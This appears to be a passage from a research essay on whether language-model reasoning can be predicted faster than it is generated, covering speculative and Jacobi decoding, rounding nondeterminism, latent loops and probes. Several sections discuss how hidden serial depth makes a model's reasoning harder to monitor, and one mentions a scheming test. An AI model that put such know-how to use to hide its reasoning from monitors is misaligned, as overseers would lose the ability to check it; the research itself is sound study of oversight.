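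His distinction between the loop-free network and the outer loop is right and agrees with the theorems, but one of his examples is less convincing. He trained a small transformer with two attention blocks and about 400,000 weights to continue sequences of brackets. In one case where the brackets were already balanced, it gave a 15 per cent probability to another closing bracket, which is never correct there. It also failed on long sequences, and he suggests that such networks are too computationally shallow to count brackets reliably. But matching brackets is within TC0, and some transformer can do it in one pass at any length, so the failure is better evidence about what that network learned than about the depth of transformers in general.

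The trade-off applies much less to a network that writes out a long process than to one that has to give the outcome immediately. Rule 110 has eight cases, and a network can learn it from eight examples, but no general shortcut is known for predicting the behaviour that results from repeating it. The rule the network has to learn is highly regular, and the irreducibility appears only when the loop applies it many times. Li and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since their models struggled to learn repeated squaring without a chain of thought.

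Training a model to reason is harder than this, since it must also learn which steps to write. But the trade-off doesn't prevent it from learning steps that are individually easy but unpredictable in combination. Wolfram's expectation that deep computations would fail predates reasoning models.

### What irreducibility implies for understanding a network

Some people have used irreducibility to argue against relying on interpretability, the study of what the numbers inside a network represent. They argue that training, like evolution, produces complicated systems that nobody designed in detail. Ecologists find it hard to predict how an ecosystem will respond to a new climate or an invasive species, partly because its many parts interact and the interactions can create conditions that have never existed before. An advanced AI system acting in the world would have the same features, they conclude,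 so the most efficient way to predict it would be to run it there.

On this view, people should expect robust predictions only from coarse models, which leave out most of the detail. An ecologist, for example, may forecast the mix of species in a forest without knowing which tree will fill a particular gap. Supporters accept that a detailed understanding of a network may be possible with enough time, but they doubt that researchers will have that time. They also accept that it is easier to record activity in a network than in a brain, but expect this to speed up the work only moderately.

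In this argument, irreducibility arises in a loop that includes the environment, and so is larger than the loop of writing and reading tokens. That is a sensible place for it. But some of the difficulty in the ecological examples comes from missing information, such as which species will arrive, and even unlimited computing power wouldn't supply it. The analogy also doesn't prove that any AI system is irreducible.

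It is possible to understand every step of a long run and still be unable to predict the run. The table of 1,857 rules completely describes what prompted Llama-4 does at each step of the Lag system, yet the long run remains unpredictable. Researchers who study a network's internals often want to answer a narrower question, such as whether the model represents a statement as false while writing that it is true. They can try to answer this during a particular run, after the model has done the computation. Irreducibility is a good reason to doubt that studying the weights will let anyone forecast everything an agent will do, but a much weaker reason to doubt that such study can explain or monitor what the agent is doing.

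A related argument appeals to Rice's theorem, which concerns what programs do, not how they are written. If some programs have a property of this kind and others lack it, no program can correctly check every program for it. This doesn't establish anything about most programs, which is the standard reply to people who sometimes take the theorem to mean that the only way to find out what most algorithms do is to run them. For each checker, the proof constructs a program that does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker may still be right about every program that anyone uses. Some programs are easy to predict without running them, such as one whose only instruction is to print "yes".

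The reply is correct, especially for a single forward pass, which always finishes after a known amount of computation. Rice's theorem concerns behaviour over unlimited time, but a checker can find out whether a model will write a certain word in its next 10,000 tokens by running it for 10,000 tokens.

The derivation from the time hierarchy theorem is less vulnerable to this reply in two respects. It sets a time limit, so the forecaster may run the model, but the time spent running it counts toward the limit. It also fixes one transformer in advance, and every fast predictor is wrong about that transformer on some prompts, whereas the usual statement of Rice's theorem allows a different counterexample for each checker. The reply still applies to the prompts, because the theorem doesn't show that anyone will ever use the ones on which a fast predictor is wrong, or that a model trained on human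 text will respond to them by carrying out the computation that makes it hard to predict.

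## Can a transcript be obtained faster than one token at a time?

A transformer can check a finished transcript far faster than it can write one. During writing, each forward pass needs the token from the previous pass. When the whole text is supplied, a single pass gives the model's probabilities for the next token at every position, because each position uses information only from itself and earlier positions. Anyone with the weights can then compare each token with the model's most probable choice at that point. If they all match, the text is exactly what greedy decoding would have produced. To check a sampled transcript, they also need the random seed to repeat the draw at each position.

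Checking 5,000 tokens takes about as much total work as writing them, because the model still has to multiply the vector at every position by its weights. But the serial depth is about 5,000 times smaller. For Gemma 3 27B, at up to 11,662 steps per pass, it falls from about 58 million steps to fewer than 12,000. A transcript is therefore a certificate, meaning that it can be checked in far fewer serial steps than it takes to find, much as a completed Sudoku grid is quicker to check than to fill in.

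A failed check still gives part of the transcript. Every token before the first mismatch is correct, and the model's own choice at the mismatch is the correct next token. Later tokens are unreliable because the model evaluated them as continuations of text that contains the wrong token.

### Speculative decoding

Engineers use this asymmetry to generate text faster. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses what a large one will write next, and the large one checks the guess. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, describe a cycle of three steps:

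1. The small model drafts g tokens, one after another.
2. The large model runs once on the text with the draft attached. This gives its probabilities for each drafted position and for the position after the draft.
3. The program goes through the draft from left to right and accepts or rejects each token. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement. If it accepts the whole draft, it adds one more token from the large model's probabilities.

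Each pass of the large model therefore yields between one and g + 1 tokens. A pass over six positions often takes only slightly longer than a pass over one, because the computer spends most of its time reading weights from memory, which leaves arithmetic capacity unused.

With greedy decoding, the program accepts a drafted token only if it is the large model's most probable token. With sampling, the acceptance rule must preserve the large model's probabilities. If the small model's probability for the drafted token, q, is no greater than the large model's, p, the program accepts the token. Otherwise it accepts the token with probability p/q. After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens to which the small model gave a lower probability than the large model did, in proportion to each token's p − q.

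Suppose the large model gives "42", "forty" and "equal" probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the small model gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The small model drafts "42" half the time, and the program always accepts it. The small model drafts "forty" 40 per cent of the time, and the program accepts 0.24/0.4, or 60 per cent, of those drafts, which makes 0.24 overall. The program accepts 90 per cent of the "equal" drafts, which makes 0.09 overall. It rejects the other 17 per cent of drafts and replaces them with "42", the only token with a lower probability under the small model than under the large one. This brings "42" up to 0.67, so the program produces each token with exactly the large model's probability.

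If the program accepts each drafted token with the same probability a, independently of the others, the expected number of tokens per pass is

1 + a + a² + … + aᵍ = (1 − aᵍ⁺¹)/(1 − a).

The first term counts the one token that every pass yields. The second is the chance that the program accepts the first drafted token, the third is the chance that it accepts the first two, and so on. For a = 0.8 and g = 5, the sum is about 3.7 tokens per pass, so a chain of 5,000 tokens takes about 1,350 passes of the large model.

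Speculative decoding reduces serial depth but increases total computation. The large model processes six positions in each pass and keeps 3.7 tokens on average, so Leviathan and colleagues calculate that it performs 1.63 times as many operations as in ordinary decoding, even without counting the small model's operations.

### Speed-ups on reasoning models

Measured speedups vary widely. *Speculative Decoding* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on vLLM, a program companies use to serve models. With Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode, the drafter EAGLE-3, which adds a small trained layer to the large model, made generation 1.64 to 1.80 times faster on hard science and mathematics questions. Drafting by copying phrases from earlier in the text made it 1.50 to 1.58 times faster, which suggests that these chains of thought are quite repetitive.

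Chen, Liang and Liu (2026), in *DFlash*, report larger gains. Their drafter uses the large model's internal vectors to propose a block of up to 16 tokens in one pass. It made Qwen3 models in reasoning mode 3.6 to 4.6 times faster, with about 4.6 to 5.8 tokens per pass of the large model. In separate tests on serving software, the speedup for Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics fell from 5.1 times with one request at a time to 2.8 times with 32, because a computer handling many requests has less spare capacity to check tokens that the large model will reject. Such figures are hard to compare across studies. Abramovich, Ashkenazi and colleagues (2026), in *SPEED-Bench*, stress that the gain depends on the text being generated, and *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) adds that it also depends on the software, batch size, temperature and length.

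For a forecaster, the acceptance rate is more informative than the speed. In *Speculative Acceptance Does Not Decay with Position*, Meng (2026) paired a reasoning model with 7 billion weights with a related model of 1.5 billion on 500 competition mathematics problems. In a subset of 100 problems at a temperature of 0.6, the average acceptance probability was 92 per cent. Drafts of five tokens yielded 4.97 tokens per pass, close to the 4.95 that the formula predicts. The failures clustered on words such as "wait", "however" and "check", where the model may change direction. The acceptance probability for these words was about 79 per cent, and it fell to 44 per cent when the drafter came from a different family of models. For numbers and mathematical operators, it was 93 per cent or more.

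Researchers disagree about whether chains get harder to draft as they get longer. *Test-Time Speculation* (2026) reports that trained drafters yielded 3.7 tokens per pass over the first 10,000 tokens of mathematical output but only 1.5 over the last 10,000. With EAGLE-3, the figure was 1.1 after about 20,000 tokens, which is almost no gain. Meng found no such decline with ordinary small models, though his evidence stops at about 12,000 tokens. The decline seems to come more from developers training specialised drafters on short texts than from the chains becoming less predictable. DFlash also did worse on long inputs until Chen and colleagues trained it further on only 1,600 long examples.

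All these speedups are constant factors. At five tokens per pass, a chain of 5,000 tokens takes 1,000 passes and a chain of 50,000 takes 10,000. Longer drafts soon stop helping, because the expected number of tokens per pass can't exceed 1/(1 − a), where a is the probability that a drafted token is accepted. This limit is 5 for a = 0.8 and 12.5 for a = 0.92. *Scaling Speculative Decoding with Lookahead Reasoning* (2025) points out that better hardware doesn't raise it. Irreducibility is defined only up to constant factors, so none of these results refutes it.

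They do show that a much smaller model can predict most tokens when it starts from a correct text. It is much worse at predicting the whole transcript. With greedy decoding, Meng's small model agreed with the large one on 91 to 94 per cent of tokens. If it agreed on 92 per cent and the errors were independent, it would match 100 tokens in a row about once in 4,000 attempts. The small model is useful as a drafter because the large model corrects it every few tokens.

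A high acceptance rate also doesn't prove that the drafter has skipped any serial steps. A small model that had learned Rule 110 could draft a long run of cells perfectly by computing each row from the one before, using less compute than the large model. DFlash is better evidence that drafting can take fewer serial steps, since it drafts its whole block in one pass.

A drafter can also propose several alternatives for each position, which form a tree. Pankratov and Alistarh (2025), in *Speculative Decoding Speed-of-Light*, calculate a limit on how much this could help if the drafter knows the large model's probabilities exactly. The limit depends on entropy, a measure of how uncertain each token is. For a reasoning model with 8 billion weights on school mathematics, they measured an average entropy of 0.233, equivalent to choosing among about 1.26 equally likely tokens. When the tree has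 many candidates, the number of tokens per pass is roughly the natural logarithm of the number of candidates divided by the entropy. At the measured entropy, doubling the candidates adds only about three tokens per pass.

Their proof assumes that the uncertainty at each step is independent of the text so far, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. It also excludes models that always choose the same token after a given text, because their entropy is zero. The limit therefore comes from not knowing which token the large model will draw. It doesn't apply to a predictor who has the seed, for whom the relevant barrier is serial depth, based on the P-completeness argument.

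### Jacobi decoding

Jacobi decoding uses only the large model. The program fills a block of B positions with arbitrary tokens and runs the model on all of them at once. It then replaces each token with the model's top choice for that position, given the tokens currently before it, and repeats both steps until no token changes. Each round applies the parallel check described above to the current guess.

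The first token depends only on the prompt, so it is correct after one round. The second is correct after two rounds, and the whole block is correct after at most B rounds. *XPress* (2026) explains that the final text is always identical to the greedy output. But with ordinary models, the process rarely settles more than one token per round, so it is not much faster.

Jacobi decoding can take fewer passes than ordinary decoding when several tokens can be computed without waiting for one another, as in Rule 110. In the earlier example of four rows of eight cells, suppose the program first fills all 32 positions with zeros. The first new row depends only on the prompt, so all eight of its cells are correct after one round. Each later row depends on the row before it, so the second is correct after two rounds and the fourth after four. A fifth round confirms that nothing changes. Jacobi decoding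 therefore takes five passes, while ordinary decoding takes 32.

The number of rounds probably can't always be small. If it always grew only as a power of the logarithm of the chain's length, Jacobi decoding would be a fast parallel method for P-complete problems, and most theorists believe no such method exists.

Developers can train a model so that its transcripts take fewer rounds to find. *CLLMs* (2024) did this by teaching a model to jump from intermediate guesses towards the final text, and *Fast and Accurate Causal Parallel Decoding using Jacobi Forcing* (2025) reports speed-ups of up to 3.8 times with a later version. But this training changes the weights and so produces a different model. The speed-ups therefore don't show that anyone could have found the original model's transcripts as quickly.

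### Unknown seeds and rounding errors

Sampling with a seed that the forecaster doesn't know also makes transcripts unpredictable, for reasons unrelated to irreducibility. At an entropy of 0.233 nats per token, a text of 1,000 tokens is about as uncertain as a choice among 10¹⁰¹ equally likely texts. Even someone who knew every text's exact probability would almost certainly fail to predict which one the model writes. The final answer may be much more certain than the wording, and a forecaster can estimate how often each answer occurs by sampling repeatedly.

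Speculative decoding preserves the model's probabilities, but the same seed generally produces a different text than in ordinary sampling because the method uses some of the random numbers to decide which drafted tokens to accept. To reproduce a particular sampled transcript, a program would have to repeat the original draw at each position and accept only the drafted tokens that match it.

The other cause is rounding. With ordinary computer arithmetic, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that rounding need not make results vary between runs. When the company multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor, every result was identical. But the order of the additions depends on the batch size, which a customer can't see,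 so the output looks random to the customer even though the server follows fixed rules. In the company's test, software that kept the order fixed took 42 seconds to answer 1,000 requests, compared with 26 seconds for the standard software.

The format in which a computer stores numbers also affects the transcript. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) compared two common 16-bit formats on a model with 1.1 billion weights. Repeated greedy runs in the same format always agreed, but the two formats gave identical outputs only 41 per cent of the time. To predict an exact transcript, a forecaster therefore needs to know the model, its number format and its software.

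Rounding can change answers as well as wording. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) ran a reasoning model with greedy decoding on competition mathematics, using 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. The standard deviation of the model's accuracy across the combinations reached 9 per cent in a 16-bit format but was almost zero in a 32-bit format. Reasoning models often give their top two tokens nearly the same probability, so a tiny rounding error can change which one is picked.

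Speculative decoding is subject to the same errors, although in theory it leaves the greedy output unchanged. Liu, Yu and colleagues found that switching it on changed the outputs, but so did changing only the batch size. Without speculative decoding, responses to the same prompts averaged 737 tokens at a batch size of 1 and 674 at a batch size of 32.

### How one token redirects a chain

Thinking Machines compared 1,000 greedy runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman". Every response was the same up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". The responses first differed at the next token, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". They split further after that, and the most common text appeared only 78 times.

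Either name for Feynman's birthplace leaves the meaning much the same. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) expects this of most alternative tokens, but proposes that replacing certain "forking tokens" with another probable token significantly changes the outcome. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) describes three possible cases in school mathematics problems. In one, a small Llama model wrote "There are 4 friends" followed by a comma, then left the birthday host out of its calculation. After the researchers weakened the model's preference for common tokens, it wrote "invited" instead of the comma, counted the host and got the right answer. In all three cases, the original model had already ranked the alternative token second or third. But the researchers' change also affected the rest of the text, so these examples don't prove that the single token made the difference.

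Branching is a particular problem when you replace a model with an approximation that needs less compute. A distilled copy may give nearly the right probability to every token and still choose differently when two tokens are almost tied. From then on, it is continuing a different text. The copy may still predict the model's answer if both texts lead to it, but otherwise the forecast can be wrong even though the copy's probabilities were close at every step.

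## How much serial work can a model do without writing it down?

Parallel checking and speculative decoding work on the tokens a model writes, so they can't shorten the steps between one token and the next. If a model answers a hard question without a chain of thought, it may have used a method with less serial depth, packed more steps into its layers, or run its layers several times before writing anything. Each explanation has different consequences for a forecaster.

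### Parallel methods for step-by-step tasks

A long series of updates can have a shallow solution if only a few states are possible. Suppose a robot receives the instructions "turn right", "turn right", "face north" and "turn left". Following them in order takes four steps. But each instruction can be written as a table that gives a new direction for each of the four old ones, and a program can combine two neighbouring tables without knowing which way the robot faces. It can therefore combine the first pair and the last pair at the same time. The first pair turns the robot around, and the last pair leaves it facing west, whatever its direction before. A second round combines these two results into a table in which every entry is west.

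The same method works for any finite automaton, because each symbol the automaton reads maps old states to new ones. Combining the tables for 1,024 instructions in pairs takes ten rounds instead of 1,024 steps, but it takes more total work because each of the 1,023 combinations fills in four entries. A transformer that spends a few layers on each round could therefore follow a long series in one pass, although a fixed number of layers can't be enough for every length unless TC0 equals NC1.

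The method fails when there are too many states, as in a wide row of Rule 110, because each table needs an entry for every possible state.

### Tokens without content

Filler tokens are extra tokens, such as a row of dots or a count from 1 to 100, that contain no intermediate results. Filler in the prompt lets a model do more computation in parallel but adds almost no serial depth. For example, to check whether any two of 20 numbers add up to 100, a model could test all 190 pairs at once, one at each of 190 filler positions, and then collect the results at the last position through attention.

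*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) shows that filler can replace a chain of thought on certain tasks, but reports that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from it on common question-answering and mathematics benchmarks. It leaves open whether larger models would. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a post about OpenAI's current flagship model, found a gain on competition mathematics from adding the numbers from 1 to N to the end of each question. Astra scored 77 per cent without filler. Ten numbers added 2.1 percentage points, 100 added 9.5 and 500 added 12.4, but 1,000 did no better than 500. On a numerical test of strategic scheming, however, ten numbers lowered the score by 14 points.

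The simplest explanation of the gain in mathematics is that some of these problems need more parallel computation than a short prompt provides. The numbers were already in the prompt, so Astra couldn't have used them to record anything it had worked out.

### Steps folded into the layers

Developers can also train a model to do more computation between tokens. In 2024, Yuntian Deng, Yejin Choi and Stuart Shieber gradually removed the steps from the chains of thought they trained models on, so that the models learned to do those steps internally. In *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, Xu and Sato (2026) shortened the chains of thought of small transformers with this method and one other, and reported the better result for each length. When the task was to combine a series of 64 operations, such as rearrangements of a set of objects, the models scored 100 per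 cent with 32 written steps but 0.8 per cent with 16. When the models evaluated arithmetic expressions, their accuracy fell from 82.5 per cent with 64 steps to 48 per cent with 32.

Folding uses layers that a simple written step leaves unused. In the Rule 110 example, writing one cell needs only a small part of a 62-layer model, which could instead compute about 60 rows in a pass. Unless the model also finds a shortcut, folding can shorten a chain by at most a factor related to the model's number of layers. Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation that published Sheffield and colleagues' measure of depth, doesn't count folding as an increase in opaque serial depth, because the pass doesn't get deeper.

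### What models solve without reasoning tokens

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, gave two small open models the same questions with and without a chain of thought, changing only the system instruction. Across 25 tasks, the chain raised Llama 3.1 8B's average score from 46 to 69 per cent and Qwen 2.5 7B's from 52 to 77 per cent. The effect depended heavily on the task. The chain raised Llama's score on school mathematics from 9 to 85 per cent but lowered its score on film recommendations from 63 to 53 per cent.

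Mehrafarin and Konstas also looked for a way to get the benefit of a chain of thought without writing one. They copied internal vectors from the chain, one at a time, into a run that had to answer directly, and noted which ones led to the correct answer. From these they calculated a direction for each question and turned the last vector of the direct prompt towards it. Llama then averaged 85 per cent accuracy and wrote only about 19 tokens per question, so they concluded that the chain isn't the shortest route to the answer.

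But a forecaster cannot use this as a shortcut, because calculating the direction requires the question's own chain of thought and its correct answer. The direction may therefore just contain the answer. When the researchers used one average direction for a whole task, Llama scored 46 per cent, the same as with no change. A second network might learn to predict the direction from the prompt, but the researchers leave that to future work.

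Frontier models can do far more without a chain of thought. The Astra post used 37 benchmarks, 31 of which need only a single-token answer. The model was told to give its final answer as the first token, and it used no reasoning tokens. The table compares some of its scores, in per cent, with those of OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5.

| Benchmark, without reasoning tokens | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
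| ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) | 28 | 92 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (harder grid puzzles) | 1 | 55 |
| Chains of look-ups | 63 | 100 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 64 | 89 |
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| KenKen (number puzzles) | 3 | 15 |

The comparison isn't exact, because Astra got a different system prompt and answered each question once, whereas GPT-5.5 answered each one eight times. But these differences are unlikely to explain a rise from 1 to 55 per cent.

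Given these scores, a chain of thought could add at most 11 points to Astra's result on GPQA Diamond, compared with 45 on ARC-AGI-2 and 85 on KenKen.

The post also estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.5's was three minutes. For Astra, the 31 single-token benchmarks gave 2.5 hours, but the post treats this figure as unreliable because Astra got nearly everything right on many of them. It therefore adds ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumes that Astra would fail them all. This lowers the estimate to 19 minutes, and the post gives a probable range of 15 to 40 minutes. The earlier study that built the benchmarks had predicted that models could pass seven minutes by 2028.

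The estimate depends on how many failures one imagines, falling from about an hour with one imaginary benchmark to 16 minutes with 20. The length of task that Astra completes 80 per cent of the time varies less, from 60 seconds without the imaginary benchmarks to 90 seconds with them.

The time a person needs for a task is also a poor guide to its serial depth. A person may need an hour to recall facts or check many separate cases, which a transformer can do in parallel. Astra followed chains of up to ten look-ups without a mistake, and ten look-ups fit easily into dozens of layers. It solved fewer than a third of the Sudokus, which often require a long search. These scores are consistent with a model that can do a lot of work in parallel but only a limited amount in sequence, though they don't prove that Astra works this way.

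Even without reasoning tokens, a model may run through some of its layers more than once. Forkast, a trade publication, reports that Astra uses "recurrent depth", which would mean that it repeats some layers before writing a token. *Astra is hard to monitor* refers to the same technique but says some people have read too much into it. Redwood Research says Astra's chain of thought is much harder to monitor than those of OpenAI's previous models. It says the cause is unclear, but that the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a large part of it. If Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, as OpenAI's chief scientist says, any repetition of layers must be modest.

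### Loops inside the model

A looped transformer runs its vectors through the same layers several times before it writes a token. In continuous latent thought, the model feeds the vector at the last position back in as the next input, without choosing a token. Coconut is the best-known example. Both designs repeat a computation, as a chain of thought does, but they pass on vectors instead of words.

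Xu and Sato compare these designs with chains of thought by representing a computation as a graph. Each node is one operation, and the arrows show which results it needs. A chain of thought can evaluate one node per token, so the number of tokens grows with the number of nodes. A latent model can evaluate all the nodes at one level in a single iteration, so the number of iterations grows only with the graph's depth. Adding 1,024 numbers in pairs takes 1,023 tokens in a chain of thought and ten iterations in a latent model. Computing 1,000 rows of Rule 110 takes a million tokens in a chain of thought and 1,000 iterations in a latent model.

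To be this efficient, the latent model needs vectors large enough to hold many results at once, so it has to grow with the graph, and Xu and Sato allow a different model for each input length. A looped transformer also recomputes every position at each iteration, so it saves serial depth but not necessarily total work.

They turn the comparison into a theorem about circuits like those in TC0, but whose depth grows as a power of log n. With (log n)ᵏ iterations, latent models can solve exactly the problems that such circuits solve at depth (log n)ᵏ. Chains with the same number of tokens can solve only problems that circuits solve at depth (log n)ᵏ⁻¹. The proof extends the argument that a circuit can try all very short chains at once. For an input of 1,024 tokens, log n is ten, so a chain of 100 tokens splits into ten blocks of ten. A constant-depth circuit can replace each block, which leaves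 ten stages instead of 100. Latent models are strictly more powerful only if the deeper circuits can solve more problems than the shallower ones, which nobody has proved.

The experimental results match the theory. On the task with 64 operations, a looped transformer scored 0.8 per cent with four loops and 100 per cent with six. Combining 64 tables in pairs also takes six rounds, though the score doesn't show that the model learned that method. On the arithmetic task, four loops were enough to score 99 per cent, which was higher than the score with a chain of 64 steps.

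Chains of thought have an advantage when random choices help solve a problem. Suppose we want to count the ways of answering 50 yes-or-no questions that satisfy at least one of several lists of conditions. There are about 10¹⁵ ways to check, but a randomised algorithm can estimate the total from a well-chosen sample. A model that samples its tokens can use them as the random choices, whereas the latent models Xu and Sato define do nothing random until they output a token. For some problems of this kind, Xu and Sato prove that only the chain can guarantee a good estimate in a reasonable number of steps. The proof again relies on an unproved assumption, that random methods can approximate some counts that no efficient deterministic method can. The advantage comes from the randomness rather than the words, so a latent model that received random numbers could presumably match it.

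### Whether latent models go step by step

A model may not use all the hidden steps its design allows. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) studied a three-layer transformer trained with CODI, a method that teaches a model to replace a written chain of thought with a few vectors (six in their main experiments). Starting with one number, the model had to repeatedly multiply by the next number, add 1 and keep the remainder after division by 50. For the inputs 6, 9 and 4, the intermediate result is 5 and the answer is 21.

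With two multiplications, the researchers could read the intermediate result from the latent vectors. To test whether the model used it, they changed the second input and copied vectors from the original run into the changed one. Copying a vector at the start of the latent stage could restore the original answer every time, but copying a later one never did. With three multiplications, the model formed both intermediate results. With four to 31, the researchers could reliably read only the last one or two. Varying the number of latent vectors from one to 20 didn't make the model work through more of the 31-multiplication chain.

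The model could do this because many of the early inputs hardly mattered. Multiplying by 10 and keeping the remainder after division by 50 leaves only five possible results, so most of the information about earlier inputs is lost, just as "face north" erases the robot's previous direction. Of the 49 possible multipliers, 29 lose some information this way. If the divisor is a prime such as 41, no multiplier does, and the answer depends on all the inputs. With prime divisors, accuracy dropped sharply and the intermediate results were no longer readable in the latent vectors.

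Liang and Pan found the same pattern when they replaced the arithmetic with tables of states and controlled how many of the tables erased information. The model therefore seems to have found a shortcut when one existed and failed otherwise. These results come from one training method on very small models, and larger looped models may behave differently.

### Which steps count as readable

Opaque serial depth counts the steps between one readable output and the next. For a standard transformer, it is the depth of one forward pass, however much text the model writes. For continuous latent thought, Brown-Cohen and colleagues multiply the depth of a pass by the number of latent steps. With 1,000 latent steps, the opaque serial depth of a model as deep as Gemma 3 27B would rise from 11,662 to about 11.7 million. By the same reasoning, four loops through all its layers would give about 46,600.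 If a model can store vectors in a lasting memory, read them later and write new ones, the number of layers and tokens doesn't limit its opaque serial depth.

Recurrent networks pass a hidden state from each token to the next, but for some of them the pairing method from the robot example can shorten this chain of steps. Redwood Research points out that a program can evaluate Mamba, one such design, in parallel with only a logarithmic increase in depth as the text gets longer. Mamba's opaque serial depth is therefore only moderately higher than a transformer's, even if the software runs it one token at a time.

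All these figures assume a rule for deciding which outputs are readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest either testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the output, or looking at what training optimised the output to do. Redwood Research develops the second idea into a rule with three main conditions:

1. The model must have learned to produce these outputs by imitating material that people can understand, such as text, code or images.
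2. The outputs must consist only of tokens whose meanings come from that training. New tokens that a model invents for its own use don't qualify, and neither do blends of several tokens.
3. Nobody may have modified the model to treat the tokens as another kind of data, for example as a code for its internal vectors.

It adds that developers mustn't train the model by sending corrections backwards through the tokens as if they were continuous values, because the tokens could then take on meanings unrelated to language. Under these rules, a text diffusion model, which revises a whole passage at once, has low depth if it passes only tokens between revisions, but DiffusionGemma has high depth because it also passes vectors.

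Developers can apply the rule before training begins, so it is useful for deciding what to build. It is also very permissive, because it counts tokens as readable even if ordinary training turns the chain of thought into gibberish. Redwood Research accepts this because it wants to distinguish between designs rather than judge individual transcripts, and it recommends testing separately how well people can monitor a model.

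The permissive rule makes more sense for prediction than for monitoring, because a monitor has to understand the text, while a program that continues or checks a chain needs only the exact tokens.

### Predicting a model with a hidden loop

Moving the loop inside a model doesn't make its answer easier to compute. Xu and Sato cite a proof that a looped transformer can carry out any deterministic chain of thought in the same number of iterations. The transformer constructed from the time hierarchy theorem therefore has a looped version that gives the same answers, so no fast predictor can be right about the looped version on every prompt either.

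Writing out the steps gives an observer information while the model is still working. If a model writes out 1,000 rows of Rule 110, an observer who has seen row 500 can start from there and has only half the serial steps left. If the model computes the rows internally, the observer has to start from the prompt and can't tell from the output whether the model is following the rule correctly, or at all.

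Drafting also becomes harder. A token from Gemma 3's vocabulary carries at most 18 bits, so a small model can often guess it exactly. One internal vector of the 27B model takes up 86,016 bits, and a slightly wrong vector could lead to a different answer after many iterations. A developer who recorded the vectors of a latent chain could still check all its steps in parallel, as they could with a written transcript. Someone who sees only the final text would have to repeat the iterations in order.

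## How much of the answer is settled before the reasoning is written?

The theorems about chains of thought show that some chains have no large shortcut, but they do not show that the chains real models write are among them. A model may write thousands of tokens about a question it could have answered immediately. To test this, researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the outcome from the model's internal vectors before it has written any reasoning, or just after it has begun. If the probe is right, the outcome could be predicted without the rest of the chain, even if the model used the rest to reach it.

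A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the information may be present in a form that a simple classifier can't read. Probes also have a theoretical limit. Unless TC0 equals P, a forward pass followed by a probe is too shallow to solve every instance of a P-complete problem. The experiments can only show how often ordinary questions are easier than those worst cases.

### How researchers train and score a probe

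To train a probe, researchers run the model on many questions. For each one, they save the vector at a chosen layer and position and note how the run ended. The simplest probe subtracts the average vector for one outcome from the average for the other. Suppose the vectors had only two entries and averaged (3, 1) in runs that ended in "yes" and (1, 2) in runs that ended in "no". The difference is (2, −1). A new vector of (3, 2) has a dot product of 4 with this difference, while (1, 3) has one of −1, so the run that produced (3, 2) is more likely to end in "yes". Other probes use logistic regression, which learns a weight for each entry, adds up the weighted entries and converts the total into a probability. The researchers then test the probe on questions they didn't use in training.

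The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a random run that had the outcome than to a random run that didn't. If three "yes" runs score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two "no" runs score 0.6 and 0.2, the "yes" run scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC measures only the ranking, so a value of 0.9 doesn't mean that 90 per cent of forecasts are right.

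### Reading a choice before the chain begins

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five models with about 1.5 to 9 billion weights on four kinds of yes-or-no question. Their probe read the vector at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and predicted the answer the model would give after its chain of thought. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B, with accuracy in per cent.

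| Question | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain | AUROC before the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this social behaviour acceptable? | 89.8 | 88.6 | 0.996 |
| Does this statement contain an anachronism? | 87.4 | 87.8 | 0.999 |
| Is this sentence about sport plausible? | 77.8 | 89.0 | 0.956 |
| Does this conclusion follow from the premises? | 65.4 | 89.6 | 0.878 |

The probe was nearly perfect where the chain of thought didn't improve accuracy, and weakest on logical deduction, where the chain helped most. Probes on the other four models also scored lowest on logical deduction, between 0.69 and 0.78. The pattern isn't strict, since the chain added 11 points of accuracy on the sports questions even though a probe could usually predict the answer beforehand. The probe scores are also slightly too high, because they come from whichever layer did best on the test questions.

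None of these models had been trained as reasoning models. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied two that had, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They used probes on the vector just before the first reasoning token to predict whether the model would call a tool, such as a function that looks up the weather, or respond without one. They tested both models on two benchmarks, and the AUROC was above 0.95 in three of the four combinations and above 0.90 in the fourth.

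The score fell about 5 per cent of the way into the chain and was close to perfect by the end. The probe's first and last readings agreed in over 80 per cent of cases. In the rest, either the chain changed the decision or the first reading was wrong, and the agreement figure doesn't show which. Some of the decisions are also easy to predict from the prompt. For example, if the prompt lists no tools, a forecaster can expect no tool call without looking inside the model.

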